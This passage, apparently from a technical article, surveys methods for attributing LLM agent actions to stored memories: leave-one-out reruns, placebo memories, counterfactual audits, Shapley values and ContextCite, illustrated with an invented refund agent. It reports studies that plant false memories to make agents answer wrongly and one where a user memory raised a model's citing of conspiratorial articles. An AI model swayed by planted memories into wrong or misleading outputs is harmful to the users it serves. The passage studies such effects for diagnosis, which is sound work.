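To test the methods numerically, the researchers asked five people to mark the sentences they thought most likely to have contributed to each action, and kept only the sentences that all five marked. Hit@1 is the share of cases in which a method's top-ranked sentence is one of these, and Hit@3 is the share in which at least one of its top three is.

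| Method | Hit@1 | Hit@3 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop plus hold | 0.9375 | 1.0000 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.8125 | 0.9375 |
| ContextCite | 0.8125 | 0.9375 |

ContextCite deletes many random combinations of sentences and fits a simple linear model to the results. The Hit@1 scores equal 15/16 and 13/16, so drop plus hold may be ahead by as few as two cases.

The reference answers are a more serious limitation than the small sample. The annotators judged which sentences were plausible causes, but nobody can tell what caused a model's decision just by reading its input. If an odd turn of phrase had tipped the model toward the chair, a method that found it would have been marked wrong. So although the rankings agree well with human intuition, the figures don't show that drop plus hold measures influence better than leave-one-out does.

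### Testing a memory by itself

Two methods from 2026 use reruns to decide which memories an agent should have. Both compare the agent's response with one memory to its response with none, so they add a memory to an empty context instead of removing one from a full context.

Srivastava (May 2026), in *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, calls the method Causal Memory Intervention. For each candidate memory, the model answers the user's question without any memory, with that memory, and with an altered version of it. A scoring program compares each answer with the known correct one, and two differences decide the memory's fate:

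utility = score with the memory − score without memory

stability = score with the memory − score with the altered memory

The agent keeps a memory if its utility is above zero and its stability is at least zero. The stability rule is meant to reject memories whose benefit is fragile, but the formula doesn't do this. If a small alteration to a memory destroys its benefit, the altered version scores lower, so stability is positive and the memory passes. The rule rejects only memories that work better after the alteration.

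The test set had 87 questions about long conversations and 491 memories, some irrelevant and some deliberately misleading. GPT-4.1 wrote the answers. Average utility was +0.307 for useful memories, −0.009 for irrelevant ones and −0.033 for harmful ones. Agents using the method scored 0.846 on the task, close to the 0.839 of ordinary similarity search. They never selected a harmful memory, while similarity search selected nearly all 54 in the test set.

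That perfect record is partly due to the setup. Srivastava acknowledges that the software had access to labels marking memories as harmful and used them to filter the candidates. The comparison of utilities is more informative, although the harmful memories lowered the score by surprisingly little.

This design runs each condition once at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable next token. This limits random variation but also hides changes in probability that are too small to change the answer. In the refund example, a refund is the model's most likely action with or without episode A, so both runs would probably produce a refund, giving a measured influence of zero.

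A memory's effect in isolation may also be a poor predictor of its effect alongside other text. Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, tested this with an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia several times. For 1,000 questions, they deleted one document at a time from what the agent had read and reran the search from that point. They also gave each document to a model with only the question. Over 23,322 observations, the two measures of usefulness were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.026.

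One question asked for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. A passage naming the governor as Linda Lingle doesn't answer it, so the passage had no value when tested alone. But the agent needed her name for its next search. About 36% of the documents were like this one. They didn't improve an answer by themselves, but removing them made the run worse on balance. Part of the mismatch arises because the removal score also counted the quality of the next search and the number of turns, while the isolated test counted only the answer. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a score from Causal Memory Intervention as an estimate of what a memory did in a context with many others.

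The other method, *ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, October 2026), decides whether to store a new memory by testing it on possible future requests. A model invents three requests for each candidate memory: one where the memory should help, one where it should make no difference, and one where using it would be a mistake. For example, an agent might wrongly infer "user is strictly vegetarian" when the user books dinner for a vegetarian colleague. A request for a steakhouse for the user's own birthday would expose the error. The model answers every request with and without the memory, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed.

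Since two answers can differ by chance, ConMem makes two more model calls for each pair of answers. A quality judge picks the better answer without seeing the memory or knowing which answer used it. A separate auditor sees everything and decides whether the memory changed the answer in substance. The method counts a benefit only if the judge prefers the answer with the memory and the auditor attributes the change to the memory. It then adds up the points for the three requests, and an additional judge decides cases where the total is zero. The procedure takes at least 14 model calls per memory.

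Zhang and colleagues tested ConMem on 1,079 memories that real users had marked as worth storing or not, with artificial conversations around them. ConMem matched the users' choices on 811, or 75.16%. Storing everything would have matched 72.2%, the share that users wanted to keep. ConMem accepted 182 of the 300 memories that users had rejected, while storing everything would have accepted all 300. Without the auditor, accuracy fell to 55.05%, so separating the memory's effect from other differences matters for this task.

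However, the auditor can't replace repeated runs. It compares one answer given with the memory to one given without it, and infers from the text whether the memory explains the difference. Repeating both conditions would show how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. The study also tested whether ConMem's decisions match users' wishes, but a method could do well on that test while misjudging what caused a particular answer.

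### What nobody can rerun

Methods that score log-probabilities need access to them, which many commercial models don't provide. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, describes switching reasoning off to get log-probabilities from GPT-5.1. Even then, the list came back empty when the user required the answer in a fixed data format, as software often does for an agent's actions. This workaround may not be available on newer models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model has no setting for running without reasoning. Switching reasoning off would also test a different decision process from the one that issued the refund. Developers who use such models can still sample new actions and count them, though this takes the number of runs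 described above.

Retired models are a harder limit. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states that requests to retired models fail. OpenAI announced that it would shut down the chat version of GPT-5.1 on July 23, 2026, and those of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 on August 10. If the shop's agent had used one of these in June and the losses were discovered in December, the investigator could have a perfect copy of the context but no model to run it on. A rerun on the successor model would show how that model responds to episode A. It might suggest a hypothesis about the June refund but couldn't confirm it, because the same memory may influence the two models quite differently.

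Outside systems change too: by the time of the investigation, the parcel has arrived, the carrier's tracking page shows a different status, and the customer already has the money. These changes don't affect a test that stops at the agent's next action, provided the log saved the tracking result the agent saw. But if the test lets the agent continue, a live connection would give it December's data, and calling the real refund tool would pay the customer again. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools for this reason and leave real tools with side effects out of scope. A simulated carrier can return the recorded answer if the agent repeats its original query. If the agent without episode A asks something new, such as whether the parcel has cleared customs, the tester has to invent a reply, and the rest of the run depends partly on that reply.

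## Does the agent use what a memory says, or only react to its presence?

In the invented refund example, the leave-one-out test gave policy note C an influence of −15 points. The model may have applied the note's 14-day rule, or it may have become more cautious because its context contained something labeled "policy note", whatever the note said. Deleting C removes the rule, the label, some length and any hint that the shop has rules at all, so the test measures their combined effect.

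A developer might hope to stop the early refunds by wording the note's rule more clearly. That could help if the model applies the rule, but it will change nothing if the model reacts only to the label.

### Placebo memories

Researchers can keep a memory's place in the context and change what it says, much as a drug trial gives some patients a placebo, which looks like the real pill but lacks the active ingredient. The table shows the common versions, using reflection B ("refund delayed customers at once") in every row except the last, which needs a record with several steps.

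| Version | What stands in place of the memory | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | Nothing | The rest of the context |
| Empty | A heading such as "Lessons from past tasks", with no lesson under it | The heading |
| Filler | The heading and a row of meaningless symbols | The heading and roughly the length |
| Irrelevant | The heading and a lesson about storing batteries | The heading, the length and ordinary language |
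| Corrupted | The heading and B with some words replaced by error marks | The heading and much of the wording |
| Shuffled | The steps of episode A in random order | Every word, but not the sequence |

The difference between results with the lesson removed and with only its empty heading left in place shows the effect of the heading alone, while the difference between the original and filler versions shows the effect of the words. If removing lesson B lowers the refund rate but replacing its text with filler does not, the model was reacting to the presence of a lesson rather than its content. Careful studies use several placebos because an empty heading can look like a software fault and an irrelevant lesson can distract the model.

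Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, tested this on six current OpenAI and Anthropic models. The models answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections from a fixed set of ten articles per question, and each context held either no memory or one short memory about the user. The placebo memory, "The user keeps a houseplant on their desk," had no detectable effect, averaged over the models, on any of five measures of which sources they cited. A memory that the user liked a certain publisher put that publisher among the first three citations 33 to 39 percentage points more often than no memory did, and 35 to 37 points more often than the placebo did, so nearly all of that effect must come from what the memory says.

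Individual models sometimes reacted to the houseplant memory. With it in the context, Claude Fable 5.1 put right-leaning publishers among its first three citations 20 percentage points more often. But six models and five measures give 30 comparisons, and chance would make one or two of them look significant at the 5% level. When an effect is weak, the choice of baseline can determine whether it is detected. A memory that the user was a Democrat had no clear effect compared with no memory, but a small, statistically detectable one compared with the houseplant memory.

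Inserted text can also change an answer simply by disturbing the model, regardless of what the text says. In *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had a model answer questions with and without one stored web page visit, in a context that already held four others. When they paired pages with questions at random, adding the page corrected 11.8% of the wrong answers and made 14.5% of the right ones wrong. Some of the random pages contained the answer, so disturbance alone accounts for at most these percentages. Changing only the page's position altered 10% of the verdicts on whether it had helped, hurt or made no difference. A single comparison with and without a memory, on one question, is therefore weak evidence that the memory's content mattered.

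### Altered episodes and altered reflections

The largest placebo study of agent memory is by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*. They call an agent faithful to its experience if altering that experience changes what the agent does. This is a different use of the word from "faithful explanation", which concerns what an agent says about its reasons. They tested four frameworks, which differ in what they store:

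| Framework | Memories placed in the context | When it writes them |
|---|---|---|
| ExpeL | Successful episodes and reflections | Before the test |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | Past tasks with their answers, and reusable solution notes | During the test |
| ReasoningBank | Reflections only | During the test |
| G-Memory | Episodes and reflections, for a team of agents | Some episodes beforehand, the rest during the test |

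The study tested 13 language models, from the small Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its nine environments were four sets of knowledge questions, two sets of mathematics problems, two web simulations and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The researchers emptied, shuffled or replaced the episodes. They emptied, corrupted or replaced the reflections, or filled them with symbols. They also removed each kind of memory altogether, then compared success rates.

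Agents depended heavily on their episodes and much less on their reflections. The clearest figures come from G-Memory on ALFWorld, which has 134 tasks. The first four rows are for Qwen3-235B-A22B and the last two are for GPT-5.2.

| Condition | Success rate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing altered | 78.4% | 105 |
| The agents' own episodes emptied | 71.6% | 96 |
| Episodes collected beforehand replaced with irrelevant ones | 47.8% | 64 |
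| Reflections replaced with filler | 77.6% | 104 |
| Nothing altered (GPT-5.2) | 75.4% | 101 |
| The agents' own episodes shuffled (GPT-5.2) | 47.0% | 63 |

The agent completed only one fewer task when every reflection was replaced with meaningless symbols. It completed 38 fewer when the episodes were shuffled, even though all their words were kept, so the order of the steps must have mattered. The contrast held in both frameworks that ran a single agent with episodes and reflections together. In one ExpeL test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 53 on 100 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. With altered reflections, it scored between 47 and 56.

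The episodes may have crowded out the reflections. ReasoningBank stores no episodes, so it can be used to check this. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the reflections lowered success in all four areas of WebArena, a set of simulated websites. Corrupted, irrelevant and filler reflections worked about as well as the originals, and sometimes slightly better. This seems to be a placebo effect, in which the agent benefits from having a block of lessons in its context, whatever their content. But each area has only 106 to 187 tasks, so chance alone could separate two runs by 10 points or more. It is hard to see why filler made of rows of symbols would help an agent navigate a website, and only repeated runs could rule out luck.

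If an agent doesn't react to a corrupted reflection, that is weak evidence that it ignores its reflections. In the published example, error marks replace a few words but most of the advice remains legible, so an agent could still follow it. A lack of reaction to the filler or irrelevant versions is much stronger evidence, because they contain none of the original advice.

When episodes are altered, the large drops in performance show that agents react to what an episode contains, but they don't measure how much a good episode helps and may exaggerate the benefit. An episode also demonstrates how to write a valid command, and a bad example can mislead the agent. In the published irrelevant episode, the question is where Clara Novello's father was born, but the agent looks up two mathematicians and answers "yes". An agent that copies this would probably do worse than one with no example.

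### Why reflections had so little effect

Zhao and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that the reflections are often vague or unsuited to the task. They examined web tasks that an agent solved without reflections but failed with them. In between 62% and 79% of these failures for Qwen3-32B, the reflection distracted the agent from the user's goal. In others, the agent relied on an outdated understanding of the website or drew a conclusion before checking it.

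In one case, a user asked how much money to expect back for an order canceled in 2022, including shipping. One stored lesson was not to open an order's details if the total was already visible. The agent with this lesson repeated it in its reasoning, didn't open the details, and answered $2,126.32, which the evaluation marked as a failure. Without the lesson, the agent opened a canceled order and answered $365.42, which the evaluation marked as a success. But another example in the paper dates that order to May 2023, so the accepted answer seems to be for the wrong year. If so, some of the noise in the success rates comes from the grading.

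The case also fits poorly with the main finding, because this agent apparently followed its reflection. If reflections help on some tasks and hurt on others, altering them can leave average performance unchanged even though the agent used them.

Other studies also suggest that many condensed memories contain little useful information. In *Reflexion*, an agent writes a reflection after each failed attempt and then tries again. *Honest Lying* (2026) examined 121 such reflections from 16 ALFWorld tasks on which agents had got stuck, and none mentioned the object the task was about. Agents may also improve without reflections. In *VRL-Bench* (2026), an agent's success rate rose from 36% on the first attempt to 50% after further attempts with no reflections in its context, so a similar rise with reflections would be weak evidence that their content helped.

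Yang and colleagues compared full page visits with summaries of the same visits, padding every context to the same length. On questions whose answers were on the page, the full text raised the score by 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the summary raised it by 0.04. The model that wrote the summaries didn't know what the question would be, and often left the answer out. Shortened versions that kept the answer raised the score by 0.32, while those that omitted it gave no gain. In this simple setting, at least, the model used condensed text when the text contained what it needed.

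The second explanation is that the model gives recalled text too little weight. Zhao and colleagues divided the prompt into system instructions, reflections, episodes and the current run so far, and estimated how much each segment contributed to the model's output. The score builds on attention weights, which set how much information the model passes from one token to another:

score(segment) = average over tokens x in the segment of Σ_y A(x, y) × |∂L/∂A(x, y)|

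A(x, y) is the attention weight linking input token x to output token y. L is the loss, which is lower when the model gives the output a higher probability. The derivative measures how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly, so a link scores highly if its weight is large and the output is sensitive to it. This calculation was too computationally demanding for long prompts, so the researchers approximated it with the size of the gradients on the tokens' numerical representations.

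In Qwen3-32B on ALFWorld, reflections scored low at every layer, whether intact, corrupted or irrelevant. Episodes had a moderate, stable score, and the current run scored highest in the later layers. Smaller models, down to 1.7 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. When the researchers emptied the reflections, the remaining heading's score rose in the early layers and then fell, as if the model had briefly treated the slot as informative.

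These scores don't prove that reflections had no influence. They cover only the prompt before the agent's last action. If a reflection shaped the plan at step one, its influence may by then come through the steps it produced, which count as part of the current run. Averaging over tokens can also hide a short decisive phrase, such as "14 days", in a long passage. And a gradient describes the model's reaction to a tiny change, so it may not match the reaction to different text that a rerun measures.

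### Questions where neither kind of memory mattered

As a third explanation, Zhao and colleagues argue that memories add little on knowledge questions because the model already knows enough. They tested ExpeL on two more sets of questions that require combining several facts. Each score is the number of exact answers out of 100, and the ranges cover three ways of altering episodes and four ways of altering reflections.

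| | 2WikiMultiHopQA, Qwen3-32B | MuSiQue, Qwen3-32B | 2WikiMultiHopQA, Qwen3-14B | MuSiQue, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing altered | 62 | 48 | 60 | 37 |
| Episodes altered | 63–65 | 43–47 | 55–60 | 41–42 |
| Reflections altered | 63–65 | 44–47 | 56–60 | 34–44 |

On MuSiQue, all seven alterations lowered the larger model's score, and six of the seven raised the smaller model's. Both patterns are weak evidence, because all seven comparisons for each model use the same unaltered run, and an unusually high or low score on that run shifts them all in the same direction. The results are consistent with the memories making little difference. They are less consistent with the models already knowing enough, since both missed more than half of the MuSiQue answers. A simpler explanation is that the memories lacked the facts the questions required. For example, an episode about whether a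 courtier or a painter died first contains no facts about a Russian grand duke's wife.

If that is right, content should matter most when the agent can't get the information elsewhere. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) created this situation in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* by training a small model to keep notes in files during long tasks, while the software periodically replaced its context. Emptying the files at the first replacement cut average success by 14.1 points, and swapping in notes from a different task cut it by 11.5. This agent used what its notes contained, but its training had rewarded it for finishing tasks that depended on them, so the result doesn't predict what an untrained agent would do.

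Timing may matter as well. *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) reports a test of ExpWeaver, an agent that consults its memories only when it chooses to. On ALFWorld with Qwen3-32B, it scored 83.33 with real memories and 75.37 when the researchers blanked the memory text it requested. The memory store, G-Memory, holds both episodes and reflections, so the gap can't be attributed to reflections alone.

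### What equal success rates can hide

Success rates can miss a memory's influence on an agent's actions. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks with its reflections and 50 with filler. It could be solving the same 50 both times, or two sets with only 20 tasks in common. Different actions can also earn the same score on a single task. If the support agent refunds a late parcel when given reflection B but sends a tracking link when given filler, the customer may be satisfied either way, and a satisfaction score would show no effect.

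In Hagar's results, a count of cited sources would have missed much of the effect of what a memory said. The Claude models cited most of the available articles whatever their memories contained. A memory naming a preferred publisher raised that publisher's chance of being cited at all by at most 16 percentage points, but raised its chance of being cited first by 10 to 54 points. Averages can also hide differences between models. A memory that the user distrusted the mainstream media raised citations of articles with false or conspiratorial claims by 6.3 points overall. The rate rose from 24% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and fell slightly for Claude Sonnet 5.5, while the three OpenAI models never cited such an article in either condition.

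*Artifact-to-Capability* avoids the problem by holding the situation fixed and examining how a memory changes the agent's next action. This catches changes that don't show up in the final score. But a changed action isn't necessarily better, or even consistent with what the memory says.

### Two histories that lead to the same present

*Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* presents the Counterfactual Memory Audit, a test of this question designed for robots with stored histories. In the Put Back task, a robot takes a block from one of two trays and later has to return it to the same tray. By then, both trays are empty. The camera images, the arm's position and the instruction are identical whichever tray the block came from, so the robot has to rely on memory to choose the right one.

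For each pair of histories, the researchers put the robot in exactly the same current situation with either memory. They run the frozen control program once with each memory, using the same random draws, and save the two actions, a₀ and a₁, before scoring them. They score each action in two worlds, one where the block came from tray 0 and one where it came from tray 1. The audit has four levels.

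**Sensitivity** is the average distance between the two actions, in whichever direction they differ:

S = average of d(a₀, a₁)

**Choice** measures whether each action heads for the tray that its history calls for. Y is +1 for the right tray, −1 for the other one and 0 if the movement is ambiguous:

F = average of ½[Y₀(a₀) + Y₁(a₁)]

**Value** measures whether the matching memory produces more physical progress toward the right tray than the mismatched memory does, with V as the progress:

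U = average of ½[V₀(a₀) − V₀(a₁) + V₁(a₁) − V₁(a₀)]

**Reliability** is the share of pairs in which both memories lead to the right tray under every random seed tested.

The main subject was a control program called Mem-0, whose results on two tasks showed opposite patterns. In one task, Swap, a robot moves two identical blocks among three trays. The audited decision comes late in the task, when the robot has lifted a block and must pick an empty tray.

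| | Put Back (64 pairs) | Later Swap decision (24 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the action changed | 64 | 24 |
| Sensitivity S | 0.054 | 0.059 |
| Right choices | 72.9% | 50% |
| Choice F | 0.529 | 0 |
| Value U | 0.185 | −0.019 |
| Fully reliable pairs | 20 | 0 |

In Swap, the two memories always produced slightly different movements toward the same tray. That tray was right for one history and wrong for the other, so exactly 50% of choices were right. Yet sensitivity was a little higher than in Put Back, where memory guided many decisions. The size of a change in action therefore does not show whether the memory led to the right choice.

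In Put Back, about 20% of the decisions were wrong and 7% ambiguous. A pair counts as fully reliable only if the robot makes six right choices in a row. If errors at this rate were independent, only about 10 of the 64 pairs would meet that standard, but 20 did because the errors clustered. The robot chose correctly only 11.5% of the time for one target and at least 86.5% of the time for the other three. The same program had earlier completed Put Back in all 20 ordinary trials, but a robot can correct a wrong movement later in a run, so finishing the task doesn't show that each decision was right.

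In a kind of placebo test, the robot also received 48 pairs of histories with the same origin tray but different detours. The detour had a negligible effect on choice and value, within limits fixed in advance, so the origin tray seems to be the part of the history that mattered. The test covered only two mirror-image routes.

When the whole history was replaced partway through ordinary runs with one that pointed to the opposite tray, the robot followed the replacement in all 48 continuations. It also did so under a second control program. At an early point, every movement was still ambiguous, but in every run the robot later went to the tray in its memory. A memory may therefore still influence the agent even if changing it leaves the next action unchanged.

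Results were less clear on physical robots. With Mem-0 retrained for a two-armed robot, only 6 of 32 Put Back runs selected the right tray. Changing the random seed altered the arm's movements about nine times as much as swapping the memory did. The audit also provides little evidence about how often such decisions arise in everyday operation, because the researchers built the pairs deliberately.

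### The same test for the refund

For the support agent, a tester could write two versions of note C, "refund only after 14 days" and "refund only after 5 days", and keep everything else the same, including the customer's message and the parcel that is six days late. The agent should not refund under the 14-day version. The 5-day version allows a refund, so the tester counts refunding as the right action for this test. Only the note should reveal the deadline, so if the agent can look up the policy with a tool, the tool must return nothing about the deadline.

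The two notes match in length, label and tone, which removes the ambiguity of the leave-one-out test. The table shows three invented outcomes.

| What the model does with note C | Refunds with "14 days" | Refunds with "5 days" | Right choices | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts only to a policy note being there | 80% | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| Uses the number, but weakly | 80% | 97% | 58.5% | 0.17 |
| Follows the rule | 3% | 97% | 97% | 0.94 |

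The agent's choice separates the three cases even if the wording of its apology varies between runs. To measure value, the tester could score the money wrongly paid out or withheld, which would give partial credit for a half refund. Reliability would require many pairs with different customers, products and delays, each run several times in both directions. Each run should also continue until the agent pays or closes the case, since it may check the tracking page first with either note.

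This works for note C because the shop's policy determines which action is right, as the origin tray does in the robot task. Episode A doesn't determine the right action, but a tester could still write one version in which the earlier refund earned a high rating and another in which a manager reversed it. The tester would also have to adjust reflection B, which a model wrote partly from A. The 14-day policy rules out a refund on day six in both versions. If the refund rate still differs between them, the earlier refund's outcome has changed the agent's action without making a refund any more justified.

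## What if several memories support the same action?

In the invented refund example, the leave-one-out tests gave episode A an influence of 2 percentage points and reflection B an influence of 4. Suppose the developer deletes both records, keeps policy note C, and finds that the agent refunds in only 10 of 100 runs.

| Records in the context alongside note C | Probability of a refund |
|---|---|
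| A and B | 0.80 |
| A only | 0.76 |
| B only | 0.78 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

The two records have a combined influence of 70 percentage points, but their separate influences add up to only 6. Either record is enough to produce the refund, so when a test removes only one, the other still produces it.

Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a standard example, two stones hit a window at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. A natural test of whether something is a cause is whether the effect would have happened without it. Neither stone passes, because the other would have broken the window anyway, yet the window would have survived if neither had been thrown. In a related case, called preemption, one stone breaks the window and the other then flies through the empty frame. The first stone also fails the test, even though it alone broke the window, because the second would have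 broken it moments later.

Removal tests alone can't always distinguish these cases. The four probabilities in the table are compatible with a model that used both records, and with one that used B and would have used A only if B had been missing.

### Removing every copy of a fact

Long documents have the same problem, because a report may give the same figure in a chart, in the text and in the summary. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) looked for such copies in two sets of test questions. In one set, 19.5% of the usable questions had a copy of a needed fact outside the passage that the test's creators had marked as evidence.

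The researchers then took questions that a model had answered correctly and asked them again, first with the marked passage hidden and then with every known copy hidden as well. When a copy was available, 41% to 56% of the correct answers stayed correct without the marked passage but became wrong when all the known copies were hidden too. Hiding only the marked passage would not have revealed that these answers depended on the fact. The range is a rough estimate because it comes from four models with only 25 to 32 questions each.

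GPT-6.1 Sol still answered 53% of its questions correctly with every known copy hidden. It may have guessed, known the answer from training, or found a copy that the annotators missed. A memory can therefore be redundant with the model's training as well as with other memories. *Cited but Unused* (2026) gives both kinds of redundancy as the reason removal tests did poorly at judging where a claim in an answer came from. Leave-one-out tests scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

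When several passages state the same fact, removing one tests whether that passage was necessary, and removing all of them tests whether the answer depended on the fact. As Yuan and colleagues point out, neither test shows which copy the model read.

A developer who wants to remove a whole group also has to find its members. Software that automatically detected copies closed 78% of the gap between hiding one passage and hiding every annotated copy. A cruder rule, which hid everything containing a key phrase, stopped at least as many answers but hid three times the area. In the shop's memory store, a search for "refund" would also return note C, and deleting that note makes refunds more likely.

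### Memories that work only together

A leave-one-out test can also overstate the combined effect of two memories when the action depends on having both. Suppose the store holds a rule E, "refund gold members at once", and a record F, "this customer is a gold member". The agent refunds in 80 runs out of 100 if it has both, and in 10 out of 100 if it has only one or neither. Deleting either memory lowers the refund rate by 70 percentage points, so the two measured effects add up to 140 points, but deleting both memories also lowers the rate by only 70.

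One more calculation distinguishes the two kinds of pair. Writing v for the probability of a refund with the listed records in the context, the interaction between two memories is:

interaction = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

For A and B, this is 0.80 − 0.76 − 0.78 + 0.10, or −0.64. The negative sign shows that they largely duplicate each other. For E and F, it is 0.80 − 0.10 − 0.10 + 0.10, or +0.70, which shows that they work only together. The difference matters for a repair because correcting F alone would stop the refund to a customer who isn't a gold member, while correcting A alone would have almost no effect.

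### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 for dividing a group's joint payoff among its members. Applied to memories, it adds them to the context one at a time, notes how much each addition changes the probability of the action, and averages these changes over every possible order. For memory i among n memories, the formula is:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

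The sum runs over every set S of the other memories, including the empty set. The factor in front is the fraction of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i.

With note C in place throughout, A and B can arrive in two orders:

| Order | Change when A arrives | Change when B arrives |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.76 − 0.10 = 0.66 | 0.80 − 0.76 = 0.04 |
| B, then A | 0.80 − 0.78 = 0.02 | 0.78 − 0.10 = 0.68 |
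| Average | 0.34 | 0.36 |

The two values add up to 0.70, the full effect of the pair, so the method avoids both the undercount for A and B and the double count for E and F. It also removes the dependence on order that affected Qian and colleagues' gain score. But E and F get 0.35 each, almost the same as A and B, because whichever is added second accounts for the whole 0.70. A Shapley value therefore doesn't show whether a memory had a substitute or needed another memory to have an effect, so a developer also has to look at the interaction.

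The average can also hide an effect completely. Suppose either of two conflicting notes triggers a refund by itself, but the two together cancel out. Each note then raises the probability of a refund when added first and lowers it by the same amount when added second, so both get a value of zero. A leave-one-out test would detect the effect, since removing either note changes the action.

The main practical obstacle is the number of runs required. An exact calculation needs v for every possible set of memories, and each extra memory doubles the number of sets. Five memories give 32 contexts to test, ten give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million. Each context also needs many runs, for the same reasons as any other rerun.

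Permutation sampling avoids most of this work by averaging over a limited number of random orders. For 20 memories and 16 orders, the software has to test at most 306 contexts. At 100 runs per context, explaining one action still takes up to 30,600 runs.

Some systems reduce computation further by measuring each context very roughly. In *Dual-Grained Agent Memory and Shapley Context Attribution for Multimodal Agentic Learner* (2026), an agent attempts each training problem once with each of several random subsets of its stored rules. The software converts the successes and failures into Shapley contributions and adds them up over many problems. This can produce a usable estimate of a rule's average value, but a few single attempts provide very little evidence about one decision.

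### Fitting a simple model to random removals

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced the random-removal method that Qian and colleagues used for comparison. It divides the context into sources, usually sentences, and works as follows:

1. Keep or drop each source at random, with equal probability.
2. Compute the probability that the model gives to its original response in the reduced context.
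3. Repeat this, for example 32 times.
4. Fit a linear formula with one weight per source, and use the weights as scores.

The formula predicts log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. The fitting method sets most weights to exactly zero, which works well when a response depends on a few sources. In one example, 32 removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

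A linear formula assumes that effects add up, which is false for redundant memories. Fitting one to all four refund contexts, without the step that sets weights to zero, gives these predictions:

| Records alongside note C | True probability | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| A only | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| B only | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| A and B | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The fit gives A and B weights of about 1.7 and 1.8, so it correctly identifies both as important, unlike the leave-one-out test. But it predicts that deleting A would reduce the probability of a refund by 29 percentage points, when the actual reduction is 2 points.

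Larger groups of memories are harder to trace. If ten memories contain the same lesson, one of them makes a difference only when a random draw has removed the other nine, which happens once in 512 draws. A set of 32 draws will probably not include such a case. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected linearity to fail when many sources contain the same information. They suggest holding back a few removals to check whether the formula predicts their effects. This is sensible, but it can miss the problem if none of those removals takes out the whole group.

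*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) replaces the linear formula with a set of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before it. A tree can represent a rule such as "if A and B are both missing, expect no refund". The method then extracts the most important single effects and interactions from the trees. In tests on text and images, its predictions matched the real model's outputs better than linear fits did, and they kept improving with more data after the linear fits leveled off.

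ProxySPEX relies on a pattern that its creators observed in language models, in which an important combination usually contains smaller combinations that also matter. Butler and colleagues found that the trees do worse when this pattern is absent. The two conflicting notes lack this pattern, because neither note has any effect on average and the effect depends entirely on the combination.

### MeClear

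Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MeClear*, apply Shapley values to memories that make an agent's answers wrong. Their paper proves that leave-one-out tests have a blind spot for redundant harm. Suppose memories i and j are perfect substitutes, and having either or both in the context lowers the agent's score by Δ:

v(S) = u(S without i and j) − Δ, if S contains i or j

v(S) = u(S without i and j), otherwise

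Here v is the score and u is the part of it that depends on the other memories. When i and j are both in the context, deleting i doesn't change the score because j remains, so the leave-one-out effect of i is zero. When memories are added in random order, i comes before j half the time and lowers the score by Δ. The other half of the time, j has already lowered the score and adding i changes nothing. The Shapley value of i is therefore −Δ/2, and the same argument applies to j. In a group of r substitutes, each has a Shapley value of −Δ/r.

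Most memories with no leave-one-out effect are probably irrelevant, and the theorem doesn't imply that any particular one is harmful. Shapley values also shrink toward zero as the group of substitutes grows. MeClear treats a memory as harmful only if its value is below −0.05. Fourteen perfect substitutes with a combined effect of −0.70 would each get exactly −0.05, so MeClear wouldn't treat any of them as harmful.

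After estimating the values from 16 random orders, MeClear ranks the harmful memories and tries deleting the worst one, then the worst two, and so on. It chooses the deletion that gives the largest improvement, or the smallest such deletion if several tie, provided the agent then answers correctly. It removes the memories only from the context for this question, not from the store.

To test the method, the researchers planted false memories in the context for questions about ten long conversations. Kimi-k2.6 answered and another model judged the answers. They kept 745 cases in which reruns had confirmed how the planted memories behaved:

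- In 375 cases, a single memory made the answer wrong.
- In 285 redundant cases, either of two memories was enough to keep it wrong.
- In 85 joint cases, two memories were harmless separately but caused an error together.

Recall is the percentage of planted memories that a method ranked among the k most harmful, where k is the number of planted memories. Recovery is the percentage of cases in which the agent answered correctly in two new trials after the deletion.

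| Fault | Leave-one-out recall | MeClear recall | Leave-one-out recovery | MeClear recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 68.3 | 83.2 | 87.2 | 89.6 |
| Redundant | 12.3 | 83.2 | 6.3 | 68.4 |
| Joint | – | 87.1 | 91.8 | 91.8 |

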